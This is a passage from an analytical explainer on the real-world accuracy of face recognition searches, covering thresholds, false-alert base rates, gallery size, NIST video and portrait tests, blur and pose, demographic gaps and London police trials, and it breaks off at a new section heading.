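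Missing gallery photos can cause more failed searches than the algorithm does. For their airport simulation, Grother and colleagues had departure photos of 128,384 travellers, but only 122,387 of them also had a photo from an earlier airport arrival. The other 4.7% could not be matched. With one reference photo per person, the best algorithm missed only 0.13% of the travellers who were in the gallery. A border agency may have no photo of first-time visitors, and airline staff then have to check their documents by hand, which an investigator with only a blurred video frame cannot do.

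Closed-set scores, like those from the photo-album study of 2016, leave out errors on people who are not enrolled. Suppose a system has a rank-1 accuracy of 90% in such a test and always returns its top candidate. If half of its probes in real use show people who are not enrolled, it will be right 45% of the time and name the wrong person 55%.

### A list of candidates or a threshold

NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) calls a search without a threshold an "investigation" and a search with one an "identification". In an investigation, a human examiner has to notice when the right person is missing from the list. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues, 2026) reviews several experiments on this task. In one, professional examiners compared a photo with the eight most similar passport pictures from a gallery of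 more than a million, and detected the match only about 70% of the time. In another, more accurate software made the examiners' job harder, because the wrong candidates on its lists looked more like the probe. Examiners chose the right person less often when that person was on the list, and rejected the whole list less often when that person was missing. Longer lists also led to more false alarms and fewer correct matches.

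A camera that watches a crowd can't return a list of candidates for every passer-by, because someone would have to check each list. It needs a threshold for reporting a match, and a higher threshold reduces false matches but causes more misses. People outside the gallery can cause false matches even in cooperative settings. Grother and colleagues report that in June 2019, boarding cameras accidentally photographed airline staff near the gate and matched them to passengers.

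Operators usually start with the threshold that the software's developer recommends and adjust it after testing. Grother and colleagues call this process imprecise because the false positive rate depends on image quality and on who is in the pictures. The problem extends beyond commercial systems. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025) also relies on a threshold recommended by developers in its experiment, which searches a gallery of 167 synthetic faces.

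### Why blur makes the trade-off worse

Blur lowers the scores of enrolled people towards those of strangers, so no threshold separates the two groups well. In a simplified example, suppose both sets of scores follow bell curves. The highest score a stranger gets averages 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Clear photos of enrolled people average 0.70 against their own reference photos, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If blur lowers the enrolled people's average to 0.40 and changes nothing else, the gap between the two averages shrinks from 0.40 to 0.10.

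| Threshold | Strangers wrongly matched | Enrolled people recognised, clear probe | Enrolled people recognised, blurred probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.455 | 0.1% | 99% | 29% |
| 0.400 | 2.3% | 99.9% | 50% |
| 0.350 | 16% | almost 100% | 69% |
| 0.316 | 37% | almost 100% | 80% |

The strictest threshold in the table adds almost no missed matches when probes are clear, but it misses 71% of enrolled people when probes are blurred. To recognise 80% of enrolled people from blurred probes, a system must also accept more than a third of strangers.

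The portraits that Pangelinan and colleagues shrank to 14 by 14 pixels show the same effect. With one reference photo per man, the threshold that recognised 63.2% of enrolled men also accepted 37.7% of strangers. With four photos per man, the best threshold still accepted 33.3% of strangers.

The researchers could find the best threshold only because they knew which men were enrolled. An operator doesn't know this and can't predict how blurred the next probe will be. The best threshold ranged from 0.296 to 0.519 across all their tests, mostly because probe quality varied.

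### Most alerts can be false even when few strangers match

Suppose a camera films 10,000 passers-by who are not enrolled and five people who are. The system's FPIR is 1 in 1,000, and it recognises 80% of the enrolled people who pass. It will produce about 10 false alerts and 4 true ones, so only 4 of 14 alerts, or 29%, are right.

In general, with E enrolled people, U people who are not enrolled, a recognition rate r and a false positive rate f, the share of alerts that are right is

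E × r / (E × r + U × f)

If blur cuts recognition from 80% to 30% and the false positive rate stays the same, the system still produces 10 false alerts on average but only 1.5 true ones, so about 13% of alerts are correct. Lowering the threshold to recover the lost matches would reduce that share further. In the simplified calculation above, recognising 80% of people from blurred probes meant accepting 37% of strangers. In this crowd, that would produce 3,700 false alerts and 4 true ones.

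The number of enrolled people in the crowd matters just as much. If 50 of them walked past instead of five, the original system would produce 40 true alerts and the same 10 false ones, so 80% of its alerts would be correct. Cutting the false positive rate tenfold would have the same effect if recognition stayed at 80%. Extra reference photos help less. If they raised recognition of blurred faces from 30% to 45%, the share of correct alerts would rise from 13% to 18%.

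The example also assumes one search per person. A video system may search several frames of the same passer-by, and each search is another chance of a false match. Ten searches per person could produce up to 100 false alerts, although consecutive frames look alike, so their errors would often coincide.

### Open-set tests on surveillance images

The best-known early measurement comes from *Surveillance Face Recognition Challenge* (Cheng, Zhu and Gong, 2018), which used QMUL-SurvFace, a collection of 463,507 face images of 15,573 people assembled from 17 sets of surveillance pictures. The average face is 24 by 20 pixels. The images are as the cameras recorded them, without any shrinking or blurring by the researchers.

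For the open-set test, the researchers enrolled 3,000 people, with about 20 images each. Most of the people in the probes were not enrolled. A search counted as successful if the right person was among the top 20 candidates and scored above the threshold. The researchers also tested two smaller galleries of 100 people each, one from QMUL-SurvFace and one from UCCS, a collection of photos of students taken from a distance with a high-resolution camera. The table shows the share of enrolled people found by CentreFace, the best of their five networks on the full test.

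| False positive rate | UCCS, 100 enrolled | QMUL-SurvFace, 100 enrolled | QMUL-SurvFace, 3,000 enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 96.1% | 52.0% | 27.3% |
| 20% | 94.6% | 46.0% | 21.0% |
| 10% | 90.4% | 35.0% | 13.8% |
| 1% | 80.7% | 13.0% | 3.1% |

With the better images, cutting the false positive rate from 10% to 1% reduced the number of matches by about a tenth. With the poorer images and the same number of enrolled people, it reduced the number by almost two thirds. Even 1% is ten times the rate in the crowd example.

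In open-set searches, CentreFace finds 3.1% of enrolled people at a false positive rate of 1%, which a reader would not expect from its results on other tests. It ranked the right person first in 29.9% of closed-set searches and among the top 20 in 61.1%. When it compared pairs of QMUL-SurvFace images, half of them showing the same person, it was right 88% of the time.

The reference images in QMUL-SurvFace are also poor, so the results do not directly show what a searcher with a few clear photos could achieve. Cheng and colleagues tried sharper reference images on UCCS, but the share of people found at a false positive rate of 10% fell slightly, from 87.0% to 84.6%. They attribute this to the larger difference in resolution between the reference images and the images compared with them.

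Networks have improved a great deal since 2018, but the gap between closed-set and open-set results remains. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025) reports results for one system on BRIAR, a collection of long-distance and aerial footage, using probes that include the face. The right person was among the top 20 candidates in 87.3% of closed-set searches, but in open-set searches with false positives held at 1%, the system missed 52.4% of enrolled people. Restoring the images with software trained together with the recognition network reduced this only to 49.9%. The gallery held 77,591 still photos of 184 people and 490 distractors, so a shortage of reference photos probably does not explain the misses.

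*Watchlist Challenge* (2024), a paper on a competition that used an enlarged version of UCCS with 1,000 enrolled people, still calls open-set face recognition a "significant unresolved challenge". Participants had to find the faces in each picture and then compare every detection with the gallery, including objects their software had mistaken for faces. A false detection can therefore become a false match with an enrolled person, which a test on ready-made face crops would not reveal.

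### Is the top candidate the right person or a stranger?

Researchers led by Kevin Bowyer and Michael King have looked for evidence other than the score. One method, from *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?*, checks where the top candidate's other reference photos rank. They should also rank near the top if the match is correct, but will probably rank much lower if the likeness to one photo is a coincidence.

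The researchers enrolled four photos per person and searched the gallery for each probe twice, once with that person's photos in it and once without them. They then trained a small network to distinguish the two cases using the ranks of the top candidate's three other photos. On blurred probes of African-American men, the network was right 97.4% of the time, compared with 72.5% for a threshold on the highest score.

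This comparison probably overstates the new method's advantage. The researchers chose a threshold meant to accept only one stranger in 10,000. If it rejected nearly all strangers, an average of 72.5% means it missed more than half of the enrolled people, and a looser threshold might have done much better. A more demanding comparison is with methods that merged each person's photos before scoring, which reached about 93% on the same blurred probes.

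The method also worked on photos of people in sunglasses, but its accuracy depended on the recognition network. It was right for 79% of women and 83% of men with ArcFace, and for about 95% of both with AdaFace, which was designed for low-quality images.

The method needs at least one additional photo of the top candidate and worked best with three. This is its main drawback for a searcher with few reference photos, and it means the method can't be used on a gallery with one photo per person. The researchers also trained a separate network for each demographic group and each type of image damage, so a user would need to know which network fits the probe.

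A second method needs only one reference photo per person. Pangelinan and colleagues ran each search with ten versions of AdaFace, which had the same design and training photos but different random starting values. They accepted a match only if all ten versions ranked the same person first. An enrolled person should rank first every time, but a stranger has no true match, so the top result is often a different lookalike from one version to the next. With clear probes, the ten versions produced an average of 4.3 different top matches for strangers and almost always just one for enrolled men.

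The table compares this rule with the best possible threshold for each type of probe, using one reference photo per man.

| Probe | Enrolled men accepted, best threshold | Enrolled men accepted, all ten agree | Strangers accepted, best threshold | Strangers accepted, all ten agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 99.6% | 99.9% | 0.5% | 5.7% |
| Blurred | 87.5% | 79.2% | 12.2% | 2.4% |
| Shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels | 63.2% | 27.7% | 37.7% | 1.9% |

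On degraded probes, the rule has almost the same average accuracy as the best threshold, but it misses more enrolled men and accepts fewer strangers. Its advantage is that nobody has to know the image quality in advance. When all ten versions agreed on an enrolled man, they identified the right one in at least 97% of cases, even with the smallest probes.

More reference photos make agreement more common. Increasing the number of photos per man from one to four raised the share of blurred probes of enrolled men that the rule accepted from 79.2% to 90.3%, while the share of strangers it accepted rose only from 2.4% to 2.9%. With the smallest probes, it still accepted only 36.9% of enrolled men.

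Whether this is good enough depends on how many probes show enrolled people. If half of an investigator's blurred probes show enrolled people, about 97% of the matches accepted with one reference photo would come from those probes, compared with 88% for the best threshold. In the crowd of 10,000 strangers and five enrolled people, the rule that gives 97% would accept about 240 strangers and four of the enrolled people.

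The experiments covered only one demographic group, artificially damaged images and nearly identical networks. Pangelinan and colleagues suspect that the rule could weaken in a very large gallery, where a stranger may resemble one person so closely that all ten networks return that person. There is already some sign of this in the results, since the networks most often agreed on a wrong person when the stranger's face was sharp.

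### Larger galleries contain closer lookalikes

A larger gallery is more likely to include the person in the probe, but it also contains more people who resemble that person. Grother and colleagues at NIST measured the effect on enrolled travellers by expanding a simulated airport gallery from 420 people (about one flight) to 42,000 (as at a central checkpoint). Each person had one reference photo. The researchers reset each threshold to keep the false positive rate at about 1 in 3,333.

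| Algorithm | Travellers missed, 420 enrolled | Travellers missed, 42,000 enrolled | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| CloudWalk-HR-0 | 0.18% | 0.43% | 2.4 times |
| VisionLabs-10 | 0.13% | 0.61% | 4.7 times |
| SenseTime-5 | 0.45% | 0.85% | 1.9 times |
| NEC-3 | 1.29% | 1.78% | 1.4 times |
| Microsoft-6 | 0.71% | 3.21% | 4.5 times |
| Trueface-0 | 0.66% | 3.72% | 5.6 times |

Grother and colleagues write that error rates were often three times higher in the larger galleries, which they describe as a modest loss for a hundredfold increase in size. The ranking of the algorithms also changed. VisionLabs-10 was the most accurate in the small gallery, but CloudWalk-HR-0 was the most accurate in the large one, where NEC-3 also overtook Microsoft-6 and Trueface-0. A test on a few hundred people is therefore a poor basis for choosing software for a much larger gallery.

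The misses increased because the thresholds had to rise. If the thresholds had stayed the same, a hundred times as many comparisons would have raised the false positive rate from 0.03% to roughly 3%, assuming independent errors. In a search without a threshold, the wrong person at the top of the list looks more like the stranger as the gallery grows.

Argueta and colleagues tested whether such lookalikes also fool human witnesses. They searched for eight people in galleries that did not contain them and kept the top candidate each time. The average similarity between the probe and this wrong person rose from 0.181 in a gallery of 500 images to 0.249 with 5,000 images and 0.406 with about 24,000.

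The 104 participants first learned a person's face by sorting photos. After a short break, they viewed six photos one at a time and said whether each showed that person. In some line-ups, the top candidate from one of the galleries replaced the person. Participants picked this lookalike 8.2% of the time when it came from the smallest gallery, 8.7% for the middle one and 20.2% for the largest. They correctly said that the person was absent about 60%, 57% and 38% of the time, respectively.

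Gallery size may not be the only reason for the jump. The largest gallery came from a later version of the photo collection, and going from 5,000 to 24,000 images raised similarity much more than going from 500 to 5,000. The study also used only eight target faces. The general direction is still well supported, because Argueta and colleagues cite earlier work in which a larger gallery raised strangers' scores but hardly changed those of true matches.

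If a search returns a lookalike and a witness then picks that person from a line-up, the witness seems to confirm the match independently, but both errors may come from the same resemblance. Line-ups of this kind have led to wrongful arrests. A law that took effect in Indiana in 2026 bars police from holding a line-up with a suspect found by face recognition unless they have other evidence against that person.

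### Can a small test predict accuracy in a large population?

Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, developed a formula for estimating how accuracy falls as a gallery grows. It starts with a simple case in which people match only if they share exactly the same recorded features. If four people share a postcode, sex and date of birth, a searcher who knows only those facts has a one-in-four chance of choosing the right one. For a gallery of n people, the expected share of correct matches is

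κ(n) = (1/n) Σ 1/|S(x)|

where S(x) is the group of people with the same features as person x, including x, and |S(x)| is its size. As the gallery grows, more people fall into shared groups and κ falls. The researchers describe the sizes of these groups with two numbers. One measures how much information the features carry on average, and the other how many people have rare features. They estimate both from results on small galleries and then calculate κ for a larger one.

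Accuracy can drop suddenly as the number of people grows. According to the formula, a technique that correctly identifies 99% of people among 100 and 80% among 1,000 would identify only about 21% among 10,000. Extending the first two figures in a straight line, with a loss of 19 points for each tenfold increase, would give 61%.

Face recognition accuracy declines more slowly as the gallery grows. Rocher and colleagues fitted the formula to published results for a version of FaceNet on up to a million faces. They forecast that the model would correctly identify 62% of people from a single photo in a gallery of all 7.53 billion people in the world. If the decline were steady, the model would lose about 5% of its remaining correct matches with each tenfold increase in the gallery.

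That forecast is very uncertain. Face embeddings rarely match exactly, so the reasoning about shared groups does not strictly apply. The researchers acknowledge that they have no theoretical guarantee for such cases, so they tested the formula on faces, writing style, location data and other inexact matches. Its typical error was 10 percentage points for a gallery ten times larger than the one measured, 18 points for one a hundred times larger and 23 points for one a thousand times larger. Guessing the accuracy at random would give an error of about 29 points in the last case, so the formula was only slightly better. The worldwide forecast is for a gallery about 7,500 times larger than the one measured.

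In a plain-language summary, Rocher and colleagues write that many identification techniques do well in small studies but much worse in larger and more diverse populations. Their formula can help estimate that decline, but only for enrolled people. The worldwide forecast assumes a reference photo of everyone alive. If only one person in ten had a reference photo, a system with about the same accuracy would correctly name roughly 6% of people. Without a threshold, it would give almost everyone else the wrong name.

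## Why can laboratory figures overstate performance on surveillance footage?

Most laboratory figures come from good photos of cooperative people, while surveillance cameras film people who are moving, far away or looking elsewhere. In early 2023, the best algorithm in NIST's portrait test missed 0.12% of people in a search of 12 million. In NIST's 2024 video test, the best algorithm missed 5% of people on a concourse, even though the gallery held only 48,000. The gap has narrowed a great deal since 2015. Tests leave out some things that help a real search, such as what an investigator knows about the case.

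### Which photos the newest NIST scores describe

NIST updates its one-to-many rankings several times a year. In August, IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a supplier based in France, announced that its algorithm was among the top performers in the latest round, whose portrait test searched a gallery of 12 million people. In September, *New NIST FRTE 1:N results illustrate facial recognition accuracy's multidimensionality* (Singal, 2026) reported that TrueSight Laboratories, a little-known American developer, had risen quickly to near the top.

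The rankings cover several kinds of photo. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* lists the combinations that NIST used in March 2023.

| Photos compared | Gallery size |
|---|---|
| Police portraits with police portraits | 1.6 million and 12 million |
| Police portraits with webcam photos | 1.6 million |
| Police portraits with side views | 1.6 million |
| Visa photos with border photos | 1.6 million |
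| Visa photos with kiosk photos | 1.6 million |
| Border photos taken at least 10 years apart | 1.6 million |
| Police portraits taken at least 12 years apart | 3 million |

According to NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025), staff take the visa photos with a dedicated camera, in a uniform pose, with good exposure and without glasses. The border photos are of medium quality, with some pose, cropping and exposure problems. Kiosk photos are often worse. But in all three types, the person has stopped close to the camera.

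Surveillance images have made up only a small share of the photos in these tests. NIST's 2018 evaluation used more than 30.2 million photos, of which about 90,000, or 0.3%, were faces from surveillance-style video.

The scores are easy to misread. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test* reported in February 2023 that Idemia had correctly matched 99.88% of 12 million faces. 12 million is the size of the gallery, and 99.88% is the share of searches for enrolled people that succeeded. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gave a miss rate of 0.15% for NEC, one of the leaders.

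The miss rate also depends on how NIST counts a success. On the 12-million gallery, Neurotechnology's algorithm missed 0.65% of people when false positives were limited to 0.3%, but 0.13% when the right person only had to rank first.

### What NIST found when it tested video

NIST tests face recognition on surveillance footage in a separate programme, the Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE). The first round, in 2015, covered 36 algorithms, 109 hours of video and galleries of up to 48,000 people, according to Biometric Update's *NIST report reveals the difficulties of identifying faces in video images*. *Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) Face Recognition of Non-Cooperative Subjects* (Grother, Quinn and Ngan, 2017) found that faces are much harder to recognise in video than in portraits.

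NIST repeated the test on the same scenes in 2024, with 31 algorithms from 11 developers. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) compares the best results from the two rounds.

| Scene | Enrolled | False positives allowed | Missed, best of 2015 | Missed, best of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-boarding gate | 48,000 | 1 | 9% | 0% |
| Luggage area | 4,800 | 1 | 45% | 0% |
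| Public space | 4,800 | 10 | 26% | 1% |
| Sports arena | 480 | 200 | 24% | 3% |
| Concourse | 48,000 | 10 | 35% | 5% |
| Television and press footage | 935 | 100 | 62% | 20% |

The zeros are rounded from values below half a percent. The rows are hard to compare because their gallery sizes and false positive limits differ so much. The arena test allowed 200 false positives and searched only 480 people, so its 3% was measured under much easier conditions than the concourse's 5%.

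The concourse result still gives a rough measure of the gap. Its miss rate is about 40 times the 0.12% from the portrait test, even though its gallery is 250 times smaller. There is almost no gap at the boarding gate, where people walk towards a single webcam. The size of the gap therefore depends a lot on where the camera is and what people are doing in front of it.

These are also the best results in each scene. Hom and colleagues stress that the choice of algorithm matters, so a buyer who picks a weaker one can expect more misses.

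### Distance and resolution

For the 2024 round, NIST added long-range footage, in which turbulence (moving air of different temperatures) distorts the image. The people filmed cooperated, and the cameras had long lenses. Hom and colleagues found that recognition was possible at 300 metres even in strong turbulence, with 48,000 people enrolled and a false positive rate of 1%. Accuracy fell significantly at 650 metres and beyond.

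The long-range footage in the BRIAR collection comes from a research programme of the US intelligence agency IARPA. *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* describes FarSight, a system that combines face, body shape and gait. Its developers report 34.3% fewer open-set errors than with their earlier version, but it still missed about half of enrolled people at a false positive rate of 1%.

BRIAR provides much more reference material than three clear photos of a suspect. In NIST's open-set test on long-range footage, the two galleries held an average of only 559 people, and could include both high-quality stills from several angles and close-range videos of each person walking.

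Low resolution can increase false matches as well as misses. In the talk *Face Recognition*, Grother (2026) compares a police portrait of 3,000 by 2,000 pixels with a face of 32 by 24 pixels, which has about one eight-thousandth as many pixels. In one of his examples, an algorithm gave a high similarity score to a face of that size and a larger image of a different person's face.

One possible explanation is that a network trained on few such tiny faces produces embeddings that depend more on image quality than on who the person is. If so, with a threshold chosen on clear portraits, the system would falsely match more strangers than the operator expects. Grother recommends not running such images through the network. This prevents the false matches, but the system then can't identify the person.

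### Movement and compression

Motion blur depends on the person's speed and the exposure time. Someone walking across the picture at 1.4 metres per second moves 2.8 centimetres during an exposure of a fiftieth of a second, which smears the image over nearly a fifth of the width of a face. An exposure ten times shorter would reduce the smear to about 2% of the face's width, but would need much more light or leave a grainier picture.

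Recorders and networks also compress footage to save space, and fine facial detail is among the first things lost. An investigator who receives a compressed copy can't recover that detail.

Hom and colleagues list blur, compression and old cameras among the difficulties of video. The closest test of these in FIVE is the public-space scene, filmed with a mixture of professional and older cameras. The lowest miss rate there fell from 26% in 2015 to 1% in 2024, so older equipment does not always prevent recognition. But the scenes differ in several ways at once, so the results can't show how many misses came from blur, compression or anything else.

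### Camera angle

Grother describes a "capture envelope", the range of conditions in which face recognition should work. The pose limits on his slide are 8 degrees of sideways tilt and 5 degrees of turning or nodding.

Ordinary security cameras struggle to meet such limits. A camera 1.4 metres above a person's face views it at a downward angle of about 16 degrees from 5 metres away, and the angle shrinks to 5 degrees only at 16 metres. With a 90-degree lens and a picture 1,920 pixels across, a face 15 centimetres wide covers 29 pixels at 5 metres but only 9 at 16 metres. A longer lens would increase the number of pixels on the face but reduce the area the camera covers.

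In FIVE, the television and press footage had the highest miss rate, 20%. Hom and colleagues attribute this to heads turned far to the side and to reference photos that were not standard portraits. Grother's charts show that false matches also become more common as the head turns, which makes it harder to recover the missed people by lowering the threshold.

The newest algorithms cope with much steeper head angles than the envelope suggests. Grother added his 2004 portrait to a gallery of 12 million other people and searched for it with later photos. In the 2026 version, which used ten algorithms, photos with his head turned by 90 degrees or pitched by 55 degrees returned his portrait in first place with a high score. But one photo did not return it in the top 50, and with another, only one algorithm found it, in 15th place.

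This demonstration used one man's photos, so it gives no error rate. It does suggest that the best software can now recognize a face seen from a steep angle when the picture is otherwise good. But surveillance frames tend to combine a steep angle with a small, blurred face.

### People who do not cooperate

According to MeriTalk's *NIST's FIVE Report Reveals Complex Factors Behind Facial Recognition Technology*, Grother divides the people in front of a camera into three groups. Cooperative people look straight at the lens. Non-cooperative people take no notice of it. Uncooperative people hide their faces, for example with sunglasses and a baseball cap, and are the hardest to identify.

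NIST's *Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* tests the middle group, subjects it describes as generally neither cooperative nor actively uncooperative, and puts the detection of evasion outside its scope. Its miss rates therefore probably understate how often a system would miss a burglar who knows where the camera is. The long-range results at 300 metres are even less representative of that case, because those subjects were cooperating.

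### Faces that the software never finds

Leaving out undetected faces, as some of the studies described earlier do, can raise a score considerably. Suppose a detector finds 80% of the faces in a video and the network identifies 95% of those. The whole system identifies 76% of the faces, but the score would be 95% in a test on ready-made crops.

FIVE avoids this problem. The software receives whole video clips and has to find each person, follow them from frame to frame and choose which images to search with. NIST counts a miss if none of those searches returns the right person above the threshold. A face that the detector never finds therefore counts as a miss, but overlooking a face at first isn't penalized if a later image produces a correct match.

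Even so, testers must choose which videos to include. NIST's main results on the long-range collection are for probes that include a face. *Long-Range Biometric Identification in Real World Scenarios* (2024) evaluated five systems on video from up to 500 metres and camera angles of up to 30 degrees. It treats identification without any full view of the face as a separate task. An operator would need to combine both sets of results to estimate what share of all passers-by a camera can identify.

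### Artificial blur is easier than real blur

Researchers often blur or shrink good portraits because real surveillance images of people with known identities are scarce. This also lets them change one thing at a time. But the altered portraits still have a frontal pose, even light and a neutral expression, and the image quality is reduced equally across the whole face.

In the restoration studies described earlier, restoring the faces raised accuracy by more than 85 percentage points on artificially blurred photos, but by less than 8 on images from a real indoor camera.

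Tests on small faces also suggest that laboratory figures overstate performance on surveillance footage. Most enrolled men still passed the best threshold after Pangelinan and colleagues shrank their portraits to 18 by 18 pixels. With slightly larger faces from real surveillance cameras, the best network that Cheng and colleagues tested ranked the right person first in fewer than a third of searches. The two studies' networks were eight years apart and Cheng's gallery had poor reference images, so artificial blur explains only part of the difference.

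### Error rates differ between groups of people

An average error rate can also mislead when the people in front of a camera differ from those in the test. NIST measures differences between groups by searching a gallery of 349,746 adults, born in four regions of the world, for matches to good, visa-like photos. For one algorithm NIST uses as an example, the false positive rate was about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for East European women, and about 19 times higher for West African women. For another algorithm, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women.

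Part of such a gap comes from the makeup of the gallery, which held 94,115 East Asian women but only 27,994 East European women. False matches are usually between people of the same sex and background. If they always were, the difference in numbers would account for a factor of about 3.4, leaving a factor of about 60 due to the algorithm itself. Because the gallery's makeup affects the rates, NIST warns that they do not apply to other galleries.

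The operator can't easily correct the difference, because a system normally applies one threshold to everyone. Singal (2026), in *NIST FRTE 1:1 update shows shifting leaders, persistent demographic disparities*, reported in September that the gaps persisted in the one-to-one test even as the leading developers changed.

All of these measurements used fairly good photos, and blur or coverings could make the gaps larger or smaller. There is little evidence on this, but in the sunglasses experiment in the previous section, a small gap between women and men nearly disappeared with a recognition network designed for low-quality images. Choosing such a network may therefore also reduce some of the gaps.

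Age also affects accuracy. Grother reports that an algorithm Clearview AI submitted in February 2024 missed 15.5% of females and 22.3% of males when the reference photo showed a young teenager and the probe was taken ten years later. Some other algorithms did much better, and people aged 30 to 60 were the easiest to recognise. An old school photo is therefore a poor reference for an adult, even if it is sharp.

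### Are the benchmarks too clean, too small and unrepresentative?

In *Why We Shouldn't Trust Facial Recognition's Glowing Test Scores*, Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025) argue more broadly against relying on such figures. They write that standard evaluations now report accuracy as high as 99.95%, and that organisations use these results to justify putting the technology in streets, shops and stadiums, where nobody has shown it works as well. They give three reasons.

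Their first objection is that the photos are too clean. NIST has added webcam images, which make up 14% of the dataset they discuss, but these still come from service desks. The test also includes side views, border photos and kiosk photos, so it is more varied than the 14% suggests. Even with these additions, it does not measure performance on surveillance footage, and the objection holds for the headline scores.

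Canmetin and colleagues do not mention FIVE, the obvious counterexample to the claim that NIST tests only clean images. But the FIVE results support their main point. An accuracy of 99.95% implies a miss rate of 0.05%. The best miss rates in FIVE were 100 times that on a concourse (5%) and 400 times that in television footage (20%). In the same table, miss rates were 1% or less in three of the six scenes, so surveillance footage can also be easy.

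They also argue that the galleries are too small. NIST searches 12 million people, but some companies search hundreds of millions of faces from the internet. The concern is reasonable for those searches, although the formula that Rocher and colleagues use to predict the loss of accuracy is imprecise over such a range. It matters much less for a camera that looks for a few thousand wanted people. The criticism applies better to the video tests, where the largest gallery had 48,000 people and the sports arena's had 480.

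The third objection is that the tests include too few young people. Canmetin and colleagues point to an evaluation by the UK's National Physical Laboratory, which London's Metropolitan Police cites in support of its live face recognition. That evaluation had too few people aged 12 to 18 and nobody under 12, although police have stopped schoolchildren after live face recognition matches. NIST's demographic test of searches covers only adults. Miss rates are high for people enrolled as teenagers, so leaving out young people can make a system look more accurate than it is.

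Algorithms keep improving, so old failures reveal little about new software. In FIVE, the best miss rate fell between 2015 and 2024 to about a seventh of its earlier level on the concourse and an eighth in the arena, but only to a third in the television footage. Improvement has narrowed the gap between performance on portraits and on surveillance footage, but an operator still can't tell from a portrait score how much of that gap remains at a particular camera.

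Another reply is that people make more mistakes than machines. Grother argues that software is far better than people at comparing unfamiliar faces, especially when the people are tired, rushed or untrained, and cites a 2018 comparison in which the best algorithms matched or outperformed most of the people tested. People may still be better at recognizing faces they know well, telling twins apart, and ruling someone out because of a small feature such as a scar.

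That comparison is relevant to whether police should use software or identify faces themselves, but it doesn't predict how often the software will be wrong on a rainy street. In practice, people and software also work together, and NIST said in 2017 that operators of video systems need trained experts to check the matches. If those experts are worse than the software at comparing strangers, they will catch only some of its errors.

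Canmetin and colleagues call for tests designed around particular uses, and for independent researchers to have secure access to data from real deployments. They say such research is largely missing because it is so difficult for outsiders to do.

### When a test understates performance

Some features of a test make its results look worse than those of a real search. For example, NIST's report on its 2021 boarding simulation lists factors that could make its results look better or worse.

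**Video has many frames.** A test on single images gives the software one chance to recognise a person, but someone who crosses a camera's view in ten seconds appears in about 250 frames. If only one frame in a hundred were good enough for recognition, and the frames were independent, the chance of at least one good frame would be 92%. But neighbouring frames are very similar. If the ten seconds contained only ten different views, the chance would fall to just under 10%. Extra frames help most when people turn their heads or walk towards the camera.

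FIVE already includes this benefit, because the software can choose the best frames or combine several. But it also limited each algorithm to a single processor core, without graphics chips, and to at most 1.5 seconds per person for each frame. An investigator with one important video can spend far longer processing it.

Investigators can also accept weaker scores than an automatic system can. Grother gives an example in which a search with a threshold of 45 returns nobody. Lowering the threshold to 42 produces two leads, with scores of 43.1 and 42.8, which the investigator checks in turn against other facts in the case. In a test with the threshold at 45, this search would count as a miss even if one of the leads was right.

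The time and place of a recording can rule out many candidates. A lookalike who was in prison that day, or who lives on another continent, is a much weaker lead than one who lives nearby. The software gets no such information in NIST's tests. The information helps only if the investigator treats the match as a lead, because a candidate who lives in the right city may still be the wrong person.

Mistakes in the test data can also make an algorithm look less accurate than it is. If a police database holds one person under two names, a search that finds both is correct, but one of them is counted as a false positive. Grother lists this, along with twins and siblings, as a cause of high scores between supposedly different people in the 12-million test. In 2021, NIST reported that a change to its test set involving side views, tattoos and pictures on T-shirts had lowered the miss rates of all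 algorithms, so some of the earlier misses came from the choice of images.

Photos with poor quality scores often still matched in tests by NIST, the US Department of Homeland Security and the UN refugee agency, according to *Better face recognition exposes limits of image quality scores* (Singal, 2026). A system that rejects every low-scoring image could therefore lose some correct matches.

Developers submitted the last algorithms for FIVE in September 2024, and newer ones may do better. The 11 developers also did not include several strong competitors, such as CloudWalk and SenseTime, which led some of NIST's photo rankings in 2023. The best results in FIVE may therefore not have been the best available even then.

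An agency that still runs old software can't expect the results that NIST publishes for newer algorithms, even on clear photos. Grother shows this with two photos of John Lennon taken about five years apart. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 gave the pair a score that fewer than one in two million pairs of strangers would reach. One algorithm from 2014 gave it a score that 48% of pairs of strangers would reach.

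## What have police trials and deployments measured?

Police trials and deployments have measured three different things, so their results can seem to contradict each other. In a 2022 test for British police, live cameras recognised 89% of enrolled volunteers who walked past. With 10,000 reference photos in the gallery, they would have wrongly flagged about one in 6,000 other passers-by. London's police now report 10 to 12 false alerts a year among more than three million faces, but nobody knows how many wanted people those cameras missed.

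### Three numbers from one camera

In live face recognition, software compares passing faces with a *watchlist* (the police term for the gallery) and alerts officers when a score reaches the threshold. Three numbers describe its accuracy: the recognition rate (100% minus the FNIR), the false positive rate, and the share of alerts that are correct. That share also depends on how many people on the watchlist are in the crowd.

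In *From ‘wild west’ to ‘responsible’ AI testing ‘in-the-wild’*, Yeung and Li (2025) compare trials in London, Wales, Berlin and Nice between 2016 and 2020. In ten London trials, the Metropolitan Police (the Met) scanned about 18,260 faces. Officers approached someone after an alert 27 times and confirmed 10 of those alerts as correct.

| Measure | Count | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scanned faces that led officers to the wrong person | 17 of 18,260 | 0.09% |
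| Approaches to the wrong person | 17 of 27 | 63% |
| Enrolled passers-by recognised | 10 of an unknown number | unknown |

Based on the same 17 mistakes, this system can be described as 99.9% accurate or as wrong 63% of the time. The 99.9% figure is less informative because a system that never raised an alert would score 100%. Neither figure includes alerts that officers did not follow up.

### London: 8 confirmed matches out of 42

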